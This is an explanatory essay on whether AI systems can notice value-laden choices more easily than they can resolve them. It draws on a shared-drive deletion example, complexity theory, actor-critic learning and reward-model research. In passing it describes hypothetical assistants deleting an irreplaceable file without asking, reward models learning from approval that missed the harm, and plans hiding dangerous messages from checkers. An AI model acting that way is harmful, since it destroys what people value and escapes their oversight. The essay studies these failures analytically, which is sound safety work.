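# Is recognizing a problem easier than solving it? The case of human values

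## What is the claim, and what depends on it?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Much of the difficulty comes from human values, roughly what people care about and how much. Values conflict, they differ from person to person, and nobody has written them down in a form a machine could follow. Some researchers therefore want the AI to learn them. Others hope for an AI that does useful work while knowing little about human values, by sticking to limited requests and asking a person whenever something important comes up.

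Asking only helps if the AI notices that there is something to ask about. The hope is that noticing is much easier than deciding. In its strongest form, the claim is that an AI doesn't need to know how to settle questions of value, as long as it can tell when one has come up and then ask. People do this all the time. A house-sitter who finds a box of old letters in the attic has no idea whether the owners want them, but can phone before throwing them away. If the letters turn out to be junk, the only harm is an unnecessary phone call.

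### A full drive

Suppose a family's shared drive, which holds 40,000 files, is full, and the father tells an AI assistant to free 50 GB. The most conspicuous file is a 60 GB video cache, a worthless temporary copy that an editing program left behind and could rebuild at any time. The drive also holds a 2 MB voicemail from the children's grandmother, who has since died. The voicemail is irreplaceable, but its name is a string of digits and it looks like every other audio file in its folder. Deleting it would free 0.004% of the space the father asked for.

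An assistant that deletes only the cache has done the job. But if an assistant goes through the whole drive and deletes files by common rules of thumb (old, unopened for years, no proper name), it will delete the voicemail too, and the request doesn't rule this out.

The family is the assistant's *principal*, the person or group that an AI acts for and can ask. *Detection* means noticing that a choice might matter to the principal or to somebody else, such as an aunt who has no account on the drive, without settling what to do. *Resolution* means working out which option is right given what these people value, for example whether to leave the voicemail where it is, copy it somewhere safer, or send it to the aunt. When the assistant detects something, it raises a *flag*, meaning that it stops and asks the family to decide. A *miss* is a choice that matters and gets no flag. A *false alarm*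 is a flag on a choice that doesn't matter. An assistant that went by file size would make both errors here, because it would ask about the cache and delete the voicemail without asking.

The assistant could avoid missing any important file by asking about all 40,000, but that would save the father no work. So the claim has content only if it says that the AI catches nearly everything that matters while asking no more often than its principal will tolerate. That limit depends on the people and the stakes. A family might answer ten questions about a clean-up, but probably not four hundred. Because irreplaceable files are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce so many unnecessary questions that the family overlooks the few important ones, which protects those files no better than not asking.

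### Who is counting on it

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the wiki Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a plan that needs the claim. An ambitious value learner works out what a person wants over the very long run, well enough to carry on if that person died tomorrow. In the more extreme version, if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. A narrow value learner learns the subgoals the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It doesn't pursue wildly different short-term goals of its own.

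Christiano thinks the ambitious project is very hard. It would require answers to questions on which people are unsure and contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and to unfamiliar ones such as those in population ethics, which deals with the value of lives that may or may not come to exist. The narrow project seems tractable to him, and he thinks it could achieve more than it first appears. An AI could learn robust versions of a few goals that nearly everyone has, like staying in effective control of their AI systems, without guessing about cases where human intuitions conflict. As circumstances change, such systems can keep gathering data and "query their users".

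The essay does not explain how the AI would know when to query. Even to work "without inconveniencing anyone," the scheduling assistant has to notice that the only free slot falls on a colleague's religious holiday, which nobody mentioned. The narrow plan is as modest as it looks only if an AI can notice such things while knowing little about what people care about. Otherwise, the AI has to learn much of what people care about just to know when to ask, and the plan loses most of its advantage over the ambitious one. Christiano grants that perhaps only the ambitious approach solves the problem that ultimately matters. He expects good narrow value learning to simplify the control of even superintelligent systems, but adds that the relationship is not yet well understood.

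Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, uses the term somewhat differently in *What is narrow value learning?*. He means producing the behavior people want in some narrow domain, without expecting that behavior to carry over to novel circumstances. The AI's main detection task is then to notice that it has left its domain. The voicemail is a difficult case for this version too, because an assistant that handles caches and duplicates well has left its domain when it reaches that folder, but the folder looks like all the others.

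In an 80,000 Hours interview, Max Harms goes further, setting out a plan to train AI with deference to human control as its only objective and no moral values. Such an AI would presumably still have to judge which of its thousands of small daily actions its principal would want to hear about.

AI companies have run into the same issue in practice. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how it wants its models to behave, includes an example close to the shared-drive case, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wants the assistant to detect such problems and flag them, by reasoning about which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. The company also prefers a limited role for its models. According to *Our approach to the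 Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously.

The current version fits the claim less well. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI writes that models also need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. This doesn't show that OpenAI has reversed its position. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds the new document philosophically and practically similar to the old one, and OpenAI may just want its models to resolve more cases without asking. Still, OpenAI would have had less reason to write that models need to understand values if it thought good judgment in unforeseen situations took little knowledge of them.

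Some philosophers have arrived at a similar division of labor. Ruth Chang wants machines to recognize hard choices and present them to people, as she told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, in February 2026. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, separates an Identification Problem from a Resolution Problem and considers identification potentially solvable and resolution harder, as the claim requires. But Wang still sees a difficulty with identification. Many agents give every option a single score and pick the highest. This method assumes that, of any two options, one is better or they tie, so these agents can't identify any choice as hard.

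Wang also uses "identification" more narrowly than this report uses "detection". A choice is hard in Wang's sense when neither option is better and yet they are not equal. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. Anybody can see that this choice matters, and better forecasts of what would follow from each option would not settle it. By contrast, almost nobody would spot the voicemail among the audio files, but almost anybody who did would know not to delete it. Wang also notes that choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona can be just as hard in the technical sense, though a coin toss settles it perfectly well. Whether a choice is hard is therefore a separate question from whether it is important, and the assistant on the shared drive has to recognize importance.

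### Easier in what sense?

"Easier" can mean several things in the claim, and an argument for one may not support the others. Detecting a problem might take less *computation* than resolving it, so that a machine with all the relevant facts would need fewer steps. It might take less *information* about people's values, so that the assistant could pick out the voicemail without knowing how much the family loved the grandmother, or even that they did. Or it might take less *skill*, so that a weaker system could detect a problem that only a stronger one could resolve with the same facts and time, much as a trainee nurse can tell that a patient needs a doctor.

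For the plans above, the most important sense of "easier" is needing less information. Christiano remarks that it is unclear how to solve the ambitious problem even with unlimited computing power. If so, the obstacle is not a shortage of computation, and a proof that detection takes fewer steps would not by itself show that an AI can manage with little knowledge of values. Skill also matters, since an early or cheap system may have to do the noticing, but even a highly skilled assistant cannot know that the grandmother has died if nothing on the drive records it.

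*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) supports the claim in the information sense with a formal result. It studies an agent that faces one situation after another and can ask a mentor for help. The agent never observes its payoffs, which represent the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. The agent can measure how similar two situations are, and it relies on an assumption called local generalization, under which an action is probably safe if the mentor has said it was safe in a similar situation. Roughly, the agent can act on its own when the mentor's earlier answers cover similar situations, and it needs help otherwise. The guarantees hold for every payoff function that fits the assumption, so the agent never has to find out which one is true.

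This supports the claim, but the shared drive violates the assumption. The voicemail is similar in size, format and age to a hundred recordings that the family has already told the assistant to delete. To distinguish it from them, a measure of similarity would have to include whose voice it is and whether she is still alive, and give those facts more weight than the file format. Someone would therefore have to build information about what people care about into the measure beforehand.

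*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to also earning high reward. It also discusses two earlier methods that don't need a measure of similarity. One of them, Kosoy's from 2019, has to compute a Bayesian posterior, which means updating the probability of every hypothesis it considers. This is intractable without strong assumptions, so a method that needs less information of one kind can require more computation.

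Judging a case that somebody presents is also different from noticing, unprompted, that there is a case to judge. Suppose the father asks the assistant, "Is it all right to delete Grandma's last voicemail?" Any current chatbot would tell him to keep it. But he has already noticed the problem himself, by picking one file out of 40,000 and describing it by the features that make it precious.

Arguments that detection is easy tend to start from cases like that one. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) is about AI systems that help people stay in control of them and correct their mistakes. Christiano argues that an AI doesn't need a particularly accurate model of people's preferences to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He also argues that, given a description of a proposed course of action, judging whether it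 would mislead someone is a relatively easy prediction problem compared with devising the deception. Both points are plausible, but someone still has to press the button, or write a description that includes the misleading part. Christiano also mostly sets aside how well the AI's predictions would hold up outside its training conditions.

An experiment with a simple video game shows how an agent can have one of these abilities without the other. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an agent learned to play CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help whenever it was unusually unsure what to do, for instance when the probability it gave its most likely action fell below the 20th percentile of the values seen in the original game. Asking improved its results,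 even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after reaching the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and hardly ever when it came across the moved coin in the middle of the level. The researchers consider this a failing, since an agent with a good strategy would recognize the anomaly at once instead of waiting for a mistake. A small game-playing agent is weak evidence about today's language models, but the timing matters because an assistant with the same habit would ask about the voicemail only after emptying the trash.

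Much of the case for expecting noticing to take little effort rests on three analogies. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it might take an hour, so perhaps an AI can check whether a plan touches anything important with far less effort than it would take to find the best plan. A driver can hear that an engine sounds wrong well before a mechanic knows which part has failed, so perhaps an AI can notice that a choice is unusual without being able to say what is at stake. Many people who can't cook can recognize a bad soup, and some learning systems have a critic, which estimates how good things are, alongside an actor, which chooses what to do. So perhaps judging an action is easier than choosing one.

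## Does "checking is easier than finding" apply to noticing what matters?

The sudoku analogy has a precise version in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take. For more than fifty years, theorists have compared the work of finding an answer with that of checking one, and they have defined what a problem needs for its answers to be easy to check.

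### Certificates

Suppose a host is deciding which of three people to invite: Ana, Ben and Cleo. At least one of Ana and Ben has to come, Ana won't come without Cleo, and Ben and Cleo can't both come. The host could find a guest list that works by trying all eight possibilities. But if a friend suggests inviting just Ana and Cleo, the host only has to check that one list against the three conditions.

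This is a small case of *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition is met. Each extra guest doubles the number of possible guest lists, so forty guests give about a trillion (2^40). Checking one suggested guest list still takes a single pass through the conditions. The friend's suggestion is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly.

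The theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The head of Meta asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a proposed group, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

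P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem can ignore the certificate. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that answers that are quick to check are also quick to find. Satisfiability and the Facebook problem are among the hardest problems in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for either would yield one for every problem in the class.

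NP requires a checkable certificate only when the answer is yes, as Computer Things' *The Halting Problem is a terrible example of NP-Harder* (2025) points out. Suppose the host learns that Cleo has to be there, and that Ana won't come without Ben. No guest list works any more, but no single list shows this. The host has to rule out all eight lists or find an argument: Cleo is coming, so Ben can't, so Ana must, but Ana won't come without Ben. With three guests, the argument fits in a sentence. For satisfiability in general, nobody knows whether a short argument always exists when no solution does, and most theorists doubt it. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class co-NP.

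### The theory in late 2026

In early December 2026, P versus NP was still open. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, which would mean that for some problems, finding a solution is harder than checking one. AI systems had just answered two related questions.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about a version of satisfiability called 3-SAT in which each condition mentions at most three variables. Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes roughly 1.618^n. With 100 variables that is about a billion times fewer steps, but the growth is still exponential. The hypothesis was that such improvements have a limit, so that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

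In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of roughly n·log log n/√(log n). This grows more slowly than n, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for any constant c > 0.

Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything better. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method behind the satisfiability solvers people already use. The algorithm also gives no new result for some other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a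 list of cities.

The other result, from November 2026, is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To compute the permanent, you pick one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the picks together, and add up these products for every possible way of picking. The determinant is the same sum, except that half the products get a minus sign. Determinants are quick to compute, but Anthropic and OpenAI proved that permanents are not, at least for methods that only add and multiply. Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), warns that this doesn't settle P versus NP, because such methods could be much weaker than ordinary computation. The result also bears only loosely on checking and finding, since computing a permanent is more like counting all the solutions to a problem than finding one.

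Neither result changed expert opinion much. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation and rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

These results matter less than they might seem to for an AI that has to notice things. They describe how the work grows on the worst inputs as the inputs get larger without limit, and practice can differ. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP could hold while existing solvers handle every case anyone cares about. Even if somebody found a fast, practical algorithm for everything in NP, the assistant on the family's shared drive still wouldn't know anything about the grandmother. It could find the best clean-up plan about as quickly as it could check one, but only if somebody had written down what makes a plan good.

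### Is the intuition a selection effect?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that work on P versus NP doesn't show that *verification*, checking a proposed answer, is generally easier than *generation*, producing one. People who spend a lot of time on P versus NP come to feel that it is, he says, but NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. Their experience therefore supports the claim only for problems selected for being easy to check.

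His counterexample uses computer programs, some of which halt and some of which run forever. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But checking whether a given program halts is impossible in general, because no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

Several commenters objected that the two halves of this example are about different things. Whoever writes a halting program can choose an easy one, whereas the verifier has to cope with any program at all. If both sides have to settle the same yes-or-no question, and the checker may use any method, then checking can't be harder than finding, since the checker can always ignore the proposed answer and work the question out from scratch. Another objection is that the program arrives with no evidence. "It halts within 12 steps" would be a perfectly good certificate, as Computer Things observes,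 because anyone can run the program for 12 steps and look. (The number of steps can be enormous, which keeps the problem out of NP.)

One commenter also argued that the intuition comes from ordinary life, not from NP. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Hard borderline cases don't change this, because a checker can refuse them. If I ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, I can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler.

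Wentworth answered that reviewing looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He argued that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty. The commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under the same penalty for errors, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching what goes wrong.

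That is a good reply about delegation, but it doesn't carry over well to detection. A one-in-three chance of getting caught may keep an accountant honest, but files can't be deterred, so an assistant that catches one precious file in three loses the other two. The assistant can refuse to clear a file when it can't tell whether the file is safe to delete, but then it has to ask the family. If it can clear 99% of the 40,000 files, the family gets 400 questions. To get down to ten, it has to clear 99.975% of them without clearing the voicemail by mistake.

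In other respects the halting example overstates how hard the drive is to judge. Wentworth himself says that verification gets hard mainly when an adversary is looking for an input that will fool the checker, and nobody gave the voicemail a meaningless name to trick the assistant. The assistant also has to judge only the drive in front of it. The impossibility result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are easy, such as any program with no loops or recursion. These differences help only partly, because the people who build the assistant don't know whose drive it will work on, so their method has to handle the range of things that real families keep.

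### Flaws that buyers don't notice

Wentworth later argued from everyday purchases, without relying on adversaries or mathematics. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he looks around his house at things he has bought, including a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find it bad in ways that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He didn't notice these problems when he bought it because "I don't know what to pay attention to". Manufacturers have little reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice.

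One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air from outside into the house through every gap. A buyer standing in front of it feels cold air and is satisfied. Noticing the flaw doesn't take much intelligence once somebody mentions the gaps under the doors, but few buyers think of them.

Wentworth uses this to explain why he disagrees with Christiano about delegating alignment research to AI. He expects people who delegate it to get results that are bad in ways they don't notice, much as they do with appliances.

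Some commenters doubted the premise. One said that looking into popular products mostly reveals clever design features that a buyer would never have thought of. Wentworth concedes that testing his view would take deep research into many different products, which he doesn't report having done.

A more basic reply is that checking can be hard and still be easier than finding. A buyer may miss half of a refrigerator's flaws and still find it far less work to notice the other half than to design a better refrigerator. One commenter takes the claim to be only that, in many important conditions, evaluating something is easier than producing something equally complex. People benefit enormously from relying on work they couldn't have done themselves, which would be hard to explain if they were hopeless at judging it.

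The reply successfully defends the comparison, but plans that rely on detection also need the AI to catch nearly everything that matters. An assistant might detect 60% of the precious files with a tenth of the effort needed to work out what to do with them, and the family would still lose the other 40%. Even if nobody in Wentworth's house could build a better refrigerator, his example is a fair warning that detection can miss things that matter.

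### When many answers are right

Whether checking is easier than finding also depends on how many answers are acceptable. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) analyze this in an appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They imagine a perfect device for each of several tasks and ask which devices could also be used for the other tasks.

If a question has exactly one right answer, generating that answer is at least as hard as verifying it. A perfect generator can verify a proposed answer by producing its own and comparing the two, but a perfect verifier may have to test an astronomical number of candidates to find the right one.

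Verification becomes harder than finding an answer when right answers are plentiful and the line between right and wrong is complicated. Let S be the set of all possible answers and A the set of right ones. Someone who guesses at random and runs each guess past the verifier will need |S|/|A| guesses on average, which is a million if one candidate in a million is right but only two if half are. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit, but saying exactly where its edge runs may be very hard. Having many right answers isn't enough to make verification harder, though. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can check whether a number is odd by looking at its last digit.

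The shared drive fits that description. There are many harmless ways to free 50 GB, and one of them, deleting the 60 GB video cache, takes a single step. But suppose a different program proposes a list of 9,000 files to delete and asks the assistant whether the list is all right. Checking that list is harder than producing a harmless plan, because the assistant has to work out whether any of the deletions would do harm.

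A commenter on Wentworth's appliance example points out that when you generate, you can stay within the part of a domain you understand, but when you verify, you have to handle whatever turns up. This is rather good news for someone who wants a cautious AI. Because it is hard to verify that web code is harmless, many websites have visitors post in a restricted format that can't do much damage. An assistant could similarly delete only caches and exact duplicates, and would then have less need to detect which files matter. This works only if the request can be met that way, which the father's request for 50 GB couldn't be without the cache, and if the assistant's designers were right about which kinds of file are safe to delete.

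Chandak and colleagues also separate verification from *discrimination*, the easier task of picking the right answer from a set guaranteed to contain one. Anyone who can verify answers can also discriminate, by testing each option in turn, but the reverse doesn't hold because discrimination includes no way to report that every option is wrong. They found that discrimination can be surprisingly easy. A small language model trained on the answer options alone, without seeing the questions, picked the right option 83% of the time on a two-option test of truthfulness.

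Asking an assistant which one of ten files is precious gives it a discrimination problem, which it might well solve by choosing the odd one out. On the real drive, nobody guarantees that there is a precious file to find. So if the assistant scored well on questions about sets of ten files, we would still learn little about whether it would have stopped at the voicemail.

### Where checking is cheap

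The AI researcher Jason Wei is optimistic about what easy checking will do for AI, but he grants in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking is easier than solving for some tasks and not others. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

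Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are instead of only passing or failing them.

Detection partly has some of these properties. The father can confirm in half a minute that the voicemail matters, but he can't do this for 40,000 files. He and his sister may also disagree about the letters from an old boyfriend. Feedback on mistakes is uneven too. When the assistant asks about a worthless file, the father is annoyed immediately and the designers hear about it. When it deletes a precious one, nobody may notice for years, and by then nobody remembers the clean-up. A system that learns from complaints would get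 much more feedback about its false alarms than about its misses, so it would tend to learn to ask less.

Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests makes a program easy to check. Designers could prepare something similar for detection, for example by asking a thousand families which files they would hate to lose. This might work quite well, but the answer key would consist of information about what people value, which the plan was meant to do without.

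### Who does the finding?

The claim "something on this drive matters" has a certificate, meaning a short piece of evidence that someone can check quickly. The assistant points to the voicemail, and the father confirms that it matters by listening to twenty seconds of it. In this respect, detection resembles a problem in NP, where every "yes" answer has such a certificate.

An AI that has to flag problems is doing a kind of search, so its job is closer to solving a sudoku than to checking a finished grid. In the example, the assistant has to find the file, and the father, as the principal, has the easier job of checking it. The fact that checking is easier than finding is therefore little reassurance that the AI will notice what matters.

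One of Wentworth's commenters suggested splitting the dispute into two claims, both probably true. The first is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one. The second is that finding a noteworthy example is harder than verifying that an example is noteworthy once somebody has picked it out. By the second claim, the assistant's task is harder than the father's.

If each file's importance didn't depend on other files, and the assistant had a reliable test for it, the assistant could quickly test all 40,000 files. It would need many more tests when importance depends on combinations. Two copies of a wedding video may sit in different folders, where deleting either one is harmless but deleting both is a disaster. The drive has about 800 million pairs of files, and far more groups of three. Duplicates are easy to find by other means, but a half-finished novel and the only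 file of notes explaining its ending are harder to pair up, since neither looks like a copy of the other. A computer could still run 800 million tests if the assistant had a reliable test to use.

Security researchers also find it extremely hard to tell whether a large program contains a vulnerability, but usually quite easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. Wentworth's critic takes this as grounds for optimism, because people can use AI systems to point out the flaws in other systems' work. On the drive, a second AI could check the first one's deletion list for mistakes, and the father would only have to judge what it found. But the mistakes still have to be found, and if neither AI flags the voicemail as a possible one, the father won't get the chance to judge it.

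### The all-clear

An assistant that deletes a folder without asking is in effect claiming that nothing in it matters. The plan is safe only if this is true. Like the host's "no guest list works", it is a universal claim, covering every file, every combination of files, and every person who might care. A single counterexample would refute it, but finding one file that doesn't matter can't establish it.

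Another commenter argues that, for plans in general, checking that a plan contains no hidden, dangerous message is closer to co-NP than to NP, because displaying a plan without such a message doesn't make the absence easy to see. The same problem arises when an AI reports a flaw, someone fixes it, and the AI looks again. When the reports stop, either no flaws remain or the AI can't recognize the ones that do, and an outside observer can't tell which.

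Some claims of this kind have short certificates. If the assistant can show that every file it deleted has an identical copy on a working backup drive, the family knows that no data was lost, whatever the files meant to them. But that certificate doesn't rule out other problems, such as the backup drive belonging to a cousin who was never supposed to read the letters. Certifying that the deletion caused no problems at all would require a list of every way a deletion could matter, and nobody has such a list.

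People don't have certificates for this either. A careful house-sitter who throws out a bag of newspapers can't prove that the owner wasn't saving them. People rely on a good sense of what others tend to keep, and they are usually right. So an AI may still be able to detect well without a certificate. But a certificate is what makes sudoku quick to check, and since the case that matters most has none, good detection there will have to depend on something else.

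### A test to check against

To check a Sudoku solution, you only need to know that every row, column and box must contain each digit once. Every problem in NP comes with a test of this sort, which complexity theory takes as given.

Wentworth raises this when discussing his appliances. Suppose he wants to know which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values. He has no idea how to write a formal test that the best one would pass. Even if an AI gave him a purported mathematical proof that a certain model was best, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. He concludes that the problem is outside NP.

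A commenter answered that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorists' sense. Probably no fast algorithm can count the solutions to a large satisfiability problem, but it is easy to describe a slow one that tries every assignment and counts those that work. Nobody can describe a procedure, fast or slow, for choosing a refrigerator. The commenter is right, and this point weakens the analogy more than Wentworth's own objection does, because results about P and NP don't apply to a task for which nobody has stated what counts as success.

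The father recognizes the voicemail at once, without any stated test, because he knows whose voice it is and what she meant to the family. Passwords work in a similar way. Wentworth lists them among the standard examples of easy checking, but a login page can check a password instantly only because it already holds a record made from that password. Without that record, the page couldn't tell a correct password from a wrong one. Checking is easy for a checker who already has the relevant information, and on the shared drive the principal is the one who has it.

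Noticing what matters requires a less precise test than choosing a refrigerator, and a less precise test might require much less knowledge of what people value. The comparison with sudoku doesn't support that possibility, because someone checking a sudoku starts with the complete rules.

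## Is judging easier than doing?

A person who can't cook can still recognize a bad soup. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, sometimes uses a similar division between an *actor*, which chooses what to do, and a *critic*, which estimates how good things are. The analogy holds only if the critic has the easier job.

### How a critic learns

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns one point for each patch of dirt it picks up. It is in the hallway and can go into the kitchen or the bedroom. For each place, the critic estimates how many points the robot will earn from there onward, with later points counting for less. The discount factor, γ (gamma), sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a point earned one step later counts as 0.9 points, and a point earned two steps later counts as 0.81.

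The critic's estimate for the hallway, V(s), is 5. The actor picks the kitchen. The robot finds one patch of dirt as it goes in, so the reward, r, is 1. The robot is now in a new situation, s′, and the critic's estimate for the kitchen, V(s′), is 3. The critic's error signal, δ (delta), compares what the robot got and can still expect with what the critic had predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −1.3

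A negative δ means things went worse than expected. The critic lowers its estimate for the hallway by a fraction of the error, say a tenth, from 5 to 4.87. The actor uses the same error to make "go to the kitchen" slightly less likely next time.

The −1.3 doesn't show which room would have been better. Going to the kitchen was worth 3.7 points in all. If the bedroom would have brought only 2, the kitchen was the right choice, and the critic had overestimated the hallway. The actor can find this out only by trying the bedroom occasionally and getting an even more negative error.

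Some systems have a richer critic, which estimates a value for every action in every situation. It can rank the two rooms, which leaves the actor almost nothing to do except pick the higher number. Judging every option and choosing the best one are nearly the same job when there are two options, but they become different jobs when there are too many to go through, as with all the possible ways to clean up 40,000 files.

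Another problem is that the critic can't compute δ until the robot is in the kitchen. That is fine for a robot that will clean the flat a thousand times, but the assistant on the family's shared drive needs the warning before it deletes the voicemail. An experienced critic can give some warning. If the robot has fallen down the stairs before, the critic's estimate for the top of the stairs will be low, and the actor will tend to stay away. But the robot must first fall a few times, or at least be told about falls, and the assistant can't learn by trial and error when the family has only one last voicemail from the grandmother.

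### Who supplies the reward?

The critic's job looks easy largely because the reward comes from outside. In an early version of the method, published in 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson had a simulated cart learn to balance a pole. Its only feedback was a signal when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. The critic had to learn which positions lead to failure, which is not trivial, but the signal already defined failure.

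The designers of an assistant for the shared drive could reward it with one point for each gigabyte it frees. Deleting the 2 MB voicemail would earn about 0.002 points, and nothing in the critic's error signal would reflect the harm of losing the voicemail. A critic with more data and computing power would only predict the gigabytes freed more accurately.

AI developers therefore often use human approval as the reward. People compare two responses to the same request, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the usual way of training one. For each pair, the training process tries to reduce

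−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score that the reward model gives a response, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are the other way around, the penalty is 1.31. So training pushes the preferred responses up and the rejected ones down.

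Razin and colleagues also found that a model can learn to judge answers it can't produce. They trained a small language model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles in graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is a classic problem in NP, because the route itself is the certificate. Given a real cycle and a fake one, the model scored the real one higher in 99.3% of new cases, but it never produced a real cycle when asked. The researchers also proved that a model of this type can become a perfect judge while its chance of producing a right answer rises by no more than a fixed factor, so a chance that was tiny before training can stay tiny.

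This is good evidence that judging can take less skill than doing, although picking the real cycle out of a pair is easier than judging one route on its own. It's weaker evidence that judging takes less information about what people value. The model needed a great deal of help to tell real cycles from false ones, though none to produce them, and the researchers could label every training pair correctly because a Hamiltonian cycle has an exact definition.

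When the reward is human approval, the people who approve have to supply that help, and they can only respond to what they notice. Suppose the father sees 62 GB free after the clean-up and gives the assistant a thumbs-up, not knowing that the voicemail is gone. A reward model trained on his answer learns to score this clean-up as good, and so does any critic trained on the reward model.

Reward models can also learn features that merely tend to accompany good responses. Razin and colleagues compared two types that differ only in how they compute the score. One type, which computes it from the probability the language model assigns to the exact wording of a response, relied more on superficial features of the text. It tended to do worse than the other type when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, though it did as well or better on new subjects such as math and code. An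 assistant with a critic of that type might learn to keep any file with "grandma" in its name but still delete the one whose name is a string of digits.

In reinforcement learning, then, information about what people care about enters the system through the reward. The critic needs little knowledge of values only because someone else has already applied that knowledge to the training examples.

### Checking one's own proofs

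Language models allow a more direct comparison, since the same model can write a solution and then grade it. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent math competition problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps in those solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and passed 58% of the steps.

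Each of the three models then graded its own solutions. On almost every problem, it graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it, and that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers.

That comparison is an easy test to pass, however. Suppose a model writes ten steps and gets six right, for a solving score of 60%. If it approves all ten without reading them, it will agree with the experts on six, so its grading score will also be 60%. To do better at grading, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. If it caught one of its four mistakes and approved everything else, it would score 70% for grading while missing three quarters of its mistakes. The finding does show that models can detect some mistakes they couldn't avoid making, but it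 provides little information about how many they miss.

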